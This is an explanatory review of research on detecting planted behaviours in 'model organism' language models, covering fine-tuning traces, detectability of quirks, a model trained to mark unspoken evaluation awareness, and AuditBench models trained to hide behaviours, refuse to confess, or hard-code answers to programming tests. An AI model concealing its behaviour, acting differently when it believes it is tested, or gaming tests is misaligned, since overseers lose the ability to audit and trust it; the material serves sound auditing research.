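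Adding judges removes only the errors they don't share. To clean one collection of examples, Hollinsworth and colleagues had four language models read each candidate and kept it only if all four agreed with its existing label. If each judge independently accepted 10% of wrong labels, all four would accept only 1 in 10,000. But if all four considered roleplay to be lying, they would accept every roleplay example wrongly labeled as a lie. Requiring agreement also tends to remove ambiguous cases, as Yoo and Skapars did with their data.

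A better check is to test the probe on cases where the possible explanations predict different results, as Jayabahu did with the rival. For roleplay, the test could use characters who tell the truth. Researchers may disagree about whether a character's false statement is a lie, but few would call a true statement a lie. A probe that flags honest characters has probably learned to detect roleplay rather than lying.

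## Planted behaviours and whether they are too easy to detect

Researchers can avoid many labelling problems by training a finished model to show the behaviour, because they then know what a detector should find. They did this with the secret-word models and those that answered wrongly on cue. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals.

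Fine-tuning a model to plant a behaviour can make the behaviour easier or harder to detect than if the model had picked it up naturally. The LessWrong post *on model organisms 1* distinguishes studying a model to prove what an intervention does from studying it because it has a certain property. A detector test is meant to show whether the detector responds to the property, so the result is misleading if the detector responds to the fine-tuning instead.

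Researchers still have to check what the model learned. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same questions repeatedly, but fine-tuned model organisms often did, including on questions about introspection and AI safety. If a model affirms a planted belief in half its answers and denies it in the rest, it is unclear whether the denials are lies.

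### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how visible the training itself can be. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
2. Subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
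3. Translate the average difference into words, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes.

Suppose fine-tuning changes two activations by (2, 0.9), (2, −1.1) and (2, 0.2) on three texts. The average change is (2, 0). Averaging keeps the change that is the same on every text, and the rest cancels out.

For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added this difference to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method.

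They then gave such activation results to a GPT-5 agent that could also ask the model five questions. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, although it could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. All the training documents share a subject, so a model can predict them slightly better by always representing that subject. When the researchers replaced this part of the activations with the original model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

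Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace, even with only one unrelated document for every ten on the subject. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less fully, so some of the drop in detectability may have come from weaker behaviour.

### One quirk and seven ways to train it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for the strength of the behaviour. They built 61 model organisms from two open models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: giving false baking advice, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts.

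Three of the training methods start from a finished model:

- In preference training, the model learns to favour a reply with the quirk over one without it.
- In transcript training, it imitates replies that show the quirk.
- In document training, it learns from articles, advertisements and other texts that convey the quirk indirectly.

The researchers used each method with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six techniques. The seventh, integrated training, is meant to be more realistic. It puts the quirk into the preference data used to develop the original model, and the altered examples make up less than 2.5% of that data.

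For each quirk, they adjusted the training until all versions showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They then applied four detection methods to the activation differences between each model organism and a version without the quirk.

One method used an activation reader to describe the differences on unrelated prompts. A second language model guessed the quirk from the descriptions, and a judge checked the guess. Another method, steering, added the differences to the model's activations while it wrote. The logit lens applied the model's output step to the differences and added up the probability of words related to the quirk. The Jacobian lens did the same but corrected for what later layers do to the activations.

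The table shows the logit lens results for five versions of the submarine quirk in the same base model, OLMo2-1B.

| Training | Military replies that mention submarines | Related words, last layer | Related words, one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Preference, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Preference | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Transcripts, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
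| Transcripts | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

*The last two columns give the total probability of related words among the top 100.*

The integrated model mentioned submarines most often but had the weakest trace on the last layer. The trace from unmixed transcripts was about twenty times as strong on that layer, but one layer earlier it was the weakest of the five. A researcher who examined only the earlier layer would have concluded that transcripts leave almost no trace.

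These scores also depend on having the original model for comparison. Without the subtraction, the last-layer score for unmixed transcripts falls from 68.7% to about 0.001%. Auditors investigating a natural behaviour often don't have an otherwise similar model without that behaviour, so the comparison is a kind of oracle help.

### What else changed detectability

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for the activation reader and steering in essentially every comparison. With the logit lens, however, the integrated version of the Italian food quirk scored highest, at 2.4%. That score came from a middle layer where, the researchers say, the results for this quirk did not rise above noise.

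Distillation, in which a fresh model learns by imitating another model's replies, made quirks even harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 of these students, always on a different base model from their teacher's. With quirks of similar strength, the activation reader's accuracy averaged 41.1% on the trained model organisms and 16.3% on their students. For students of preference-trained teachers, it was only 5.6%. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace in the model, whereas the quirk appears in students' training data only among their teacher's usual replies.

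For the submarine quirk, models trained on examples that a language model wrote from scratch were generally harder to interpret than models trained on adapted real conversations. Switching the base model changed the ranking of training methods for some quirks but not others.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the activation reader, it substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This is consistent with weaker behaviour causing some of the earlier drop, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

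Chance explains little of the variation. Three runs with the training data in different orders gave similar scores, though the researchers tried this only with the baking quirk, which was hard to detect anyway. Matching how often a quirk appears also rules out the simplest explanation, that some models showed it more often. The models can still behave differently, for example by mentioning submarines equally often but in different ways.

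### Scoring how natural a model organism is

Fine-tuning can also make a model organism unrealistic by damaging it. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for more natural ones. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes checking each one for general knowledge, chat quality and two kinds of naturalness.

To score reasoning, the researchers have a language model read solutions to maths problems and guess whether each came from the model organism or the original model. Accuracy of 50% means the language model can't tell the two apart. To score activations, they use the method of Minder and colleagues to translate activations into words, then count how many of those words relate to the planted behaviour. They rescale both scores so that 1 means indistinguishable from the original model.

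When Wang and colleagues rechecked 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens scored higher on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more natural reasoning (0.58), although one might expect more natural models to be harder to read. A damaged model organism can therefore make a detection method look worse than it is.

Naturalness and detectability aren't always correlated in the same direction. The researchers also trained models to show demographic biases in medical decisions. Among models biased by a patient's race, the Jacobian lens detected more of the bias in those that kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those biased by gender, it detected less in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't simply use naturalness scores to adjust a detector's result up or down. The scores are also only correlated with detectability,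 and training a model to score well on them might not make it more realistic.

To repair a model organism, the researchers move its weights part of the way back to the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights.

The merging weight q ranges from 1, which leaves the model organism unchanged, to 0, which removes the planted behaviour. For one model biased by age, q = 0.8 kept the bias at full strength, while 0.6 or less made it too weak to use. Merging gave the best combined scores for all three biases.

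Wang and colleagues also recommend preference training over imitation and advise against mixing in chat data, which made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After mixing with one chat dataset, 11.1% of reasoning texts contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data to remove strong traces from activations, but the medical models had almost no such traces, so mixing could only do harm.

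### A label for unspoken awareness

Some properties, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, vary from one prompt to the next, so a detector needs a label for each prompt. The prompt's source isn't enough to determine that label, because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its own answers with the symbol § whenever it believes it is being evaluated. It learned this from about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that do the same. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from its reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

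How often the model writes the symbol depends strongly on what its instructions say about evaluation. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the model wrote it in 5% of answers by default and in 94.3% when the instructions described an evaluation. When the instructions denied that an evaluation was taking place, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset where the researchers tried this.

The label is still incomplete. The model used the symbol mainly for prompts that looked like exam questions, and not for those where the original model's output mentioned the user's intent to test it. On one set of agent tasks, it wrote the symbol in only 0.4% of cases even when told it was being evaluated. It may have treated the instruction as false, or may not have applied the rule to tasks so unlike its training data.

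Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether detectors could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all the detectors on the original model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. Across four benchmarks, the median AUROC was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best Jacobian lens score and 0.632 for the best activation reader score. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. On one benchmark, the first word of the prompt predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, so good scores there are weak evidence of awareness.

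### What a failure or a success shows

The researchers describe their setting as easy in several respects, since the model relies on conspicuous cues. Repeating a prompt rarely changed whether the symbol appeared, so the prompt largely determined it, and the activations for the whole prompt must contain the relevant information. The detectors therefore probably scored poorly because they failed to extract that information. But they read particular positions, and the information may have been spread over others.

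The case is weaker when the test prompts don't bring out the behaviour. A model that mentions submarines only in military contexts need not represent them while writing a joke. If a detector finds nothing on such a prompt, the signal may be absent.

Szablewski and colleagues found some evidence for this using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features with verbal labels. On general prompts, only one of twelve model organisms showed more quirk-related features than noise would explain. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models did. The Italian food models mostly stayed below the noise level even on food prompts, so prompts on the right subject don't always reveal the quirk.

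A detector that succeeds on a model organism works on that organism, but it may be detecting a trace of the training. If so, its score can't serve as an oracle ceiling for natural cases. For example, the lens may have found nearly everything that the integrated training left in that layer. Its 3.4% on the integrated model would still look like a large extraction failure if a team used the 68.7% from unmixed transcripts as the ceiling.

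An oracle probe would have the same problem with the § model. A probe trained on the symbol could score very well by detecting the model's plan to write §, a plan that no natural model has.

### Whether planted models still allow fair comparisons

Defenders of model organisms can accept that the scores are inflated and still use them to compare methods. If two detectors are tested on the same models, the easier task should help both, and the better detector should still score higher.

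This works only if the planting helps all methods about equally. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests that condition directly with 56 model organisms and 14 hidden behaviours. An agent questioned each model, with or without an additional tool, and made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The researchers had installed the behaviours with documents or transcripts and then trained the models not to confess. Some models learned only by imitating discreet replies, while others also learned from confessions to avoid.

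| Behaviour installed with | Training against confession | Change in success with tools that use activations |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet replies | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Discreet replies | About 0 |
| Documents | Discreet replies and confessions to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Discreet replies and confessions to avoid | −3.8 points |

*Averages over five tools, compared with an agent that could only chat with the model.*

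These tools would have beaten plain conversation on a benchmark built only from the models in the top row, but lost to it on one built from either of the bottom two. The models were not matched for how strongly they showed their behaviours, so the type of training may not explain the whole reversal. But the *Lottery* results show large differences remain even after matching.

Some losses came from the agent rather than the tools. For a model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, one tool pointed to features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. The gap is an extraction failure at a later stage, so a low score for the agent doesn't show that the tool found nothing.

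The defence is strongest for comparisons that cover many kinds of training. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* used a second model to write varied openings, without chat formatting, for the target model to continue. It raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0% overall, but most of the gain came from models trained on documents. On models trained on transcripts and also on examples of confessions to avoid, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

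Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in several ways, with quirks of matched strength. This would show whether the ranking of methods depends on one kind of training. But as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, nobody knows which kind of training comes closest to that of future frontier models, so even an average over many kinds depends on which ones the researchers include.
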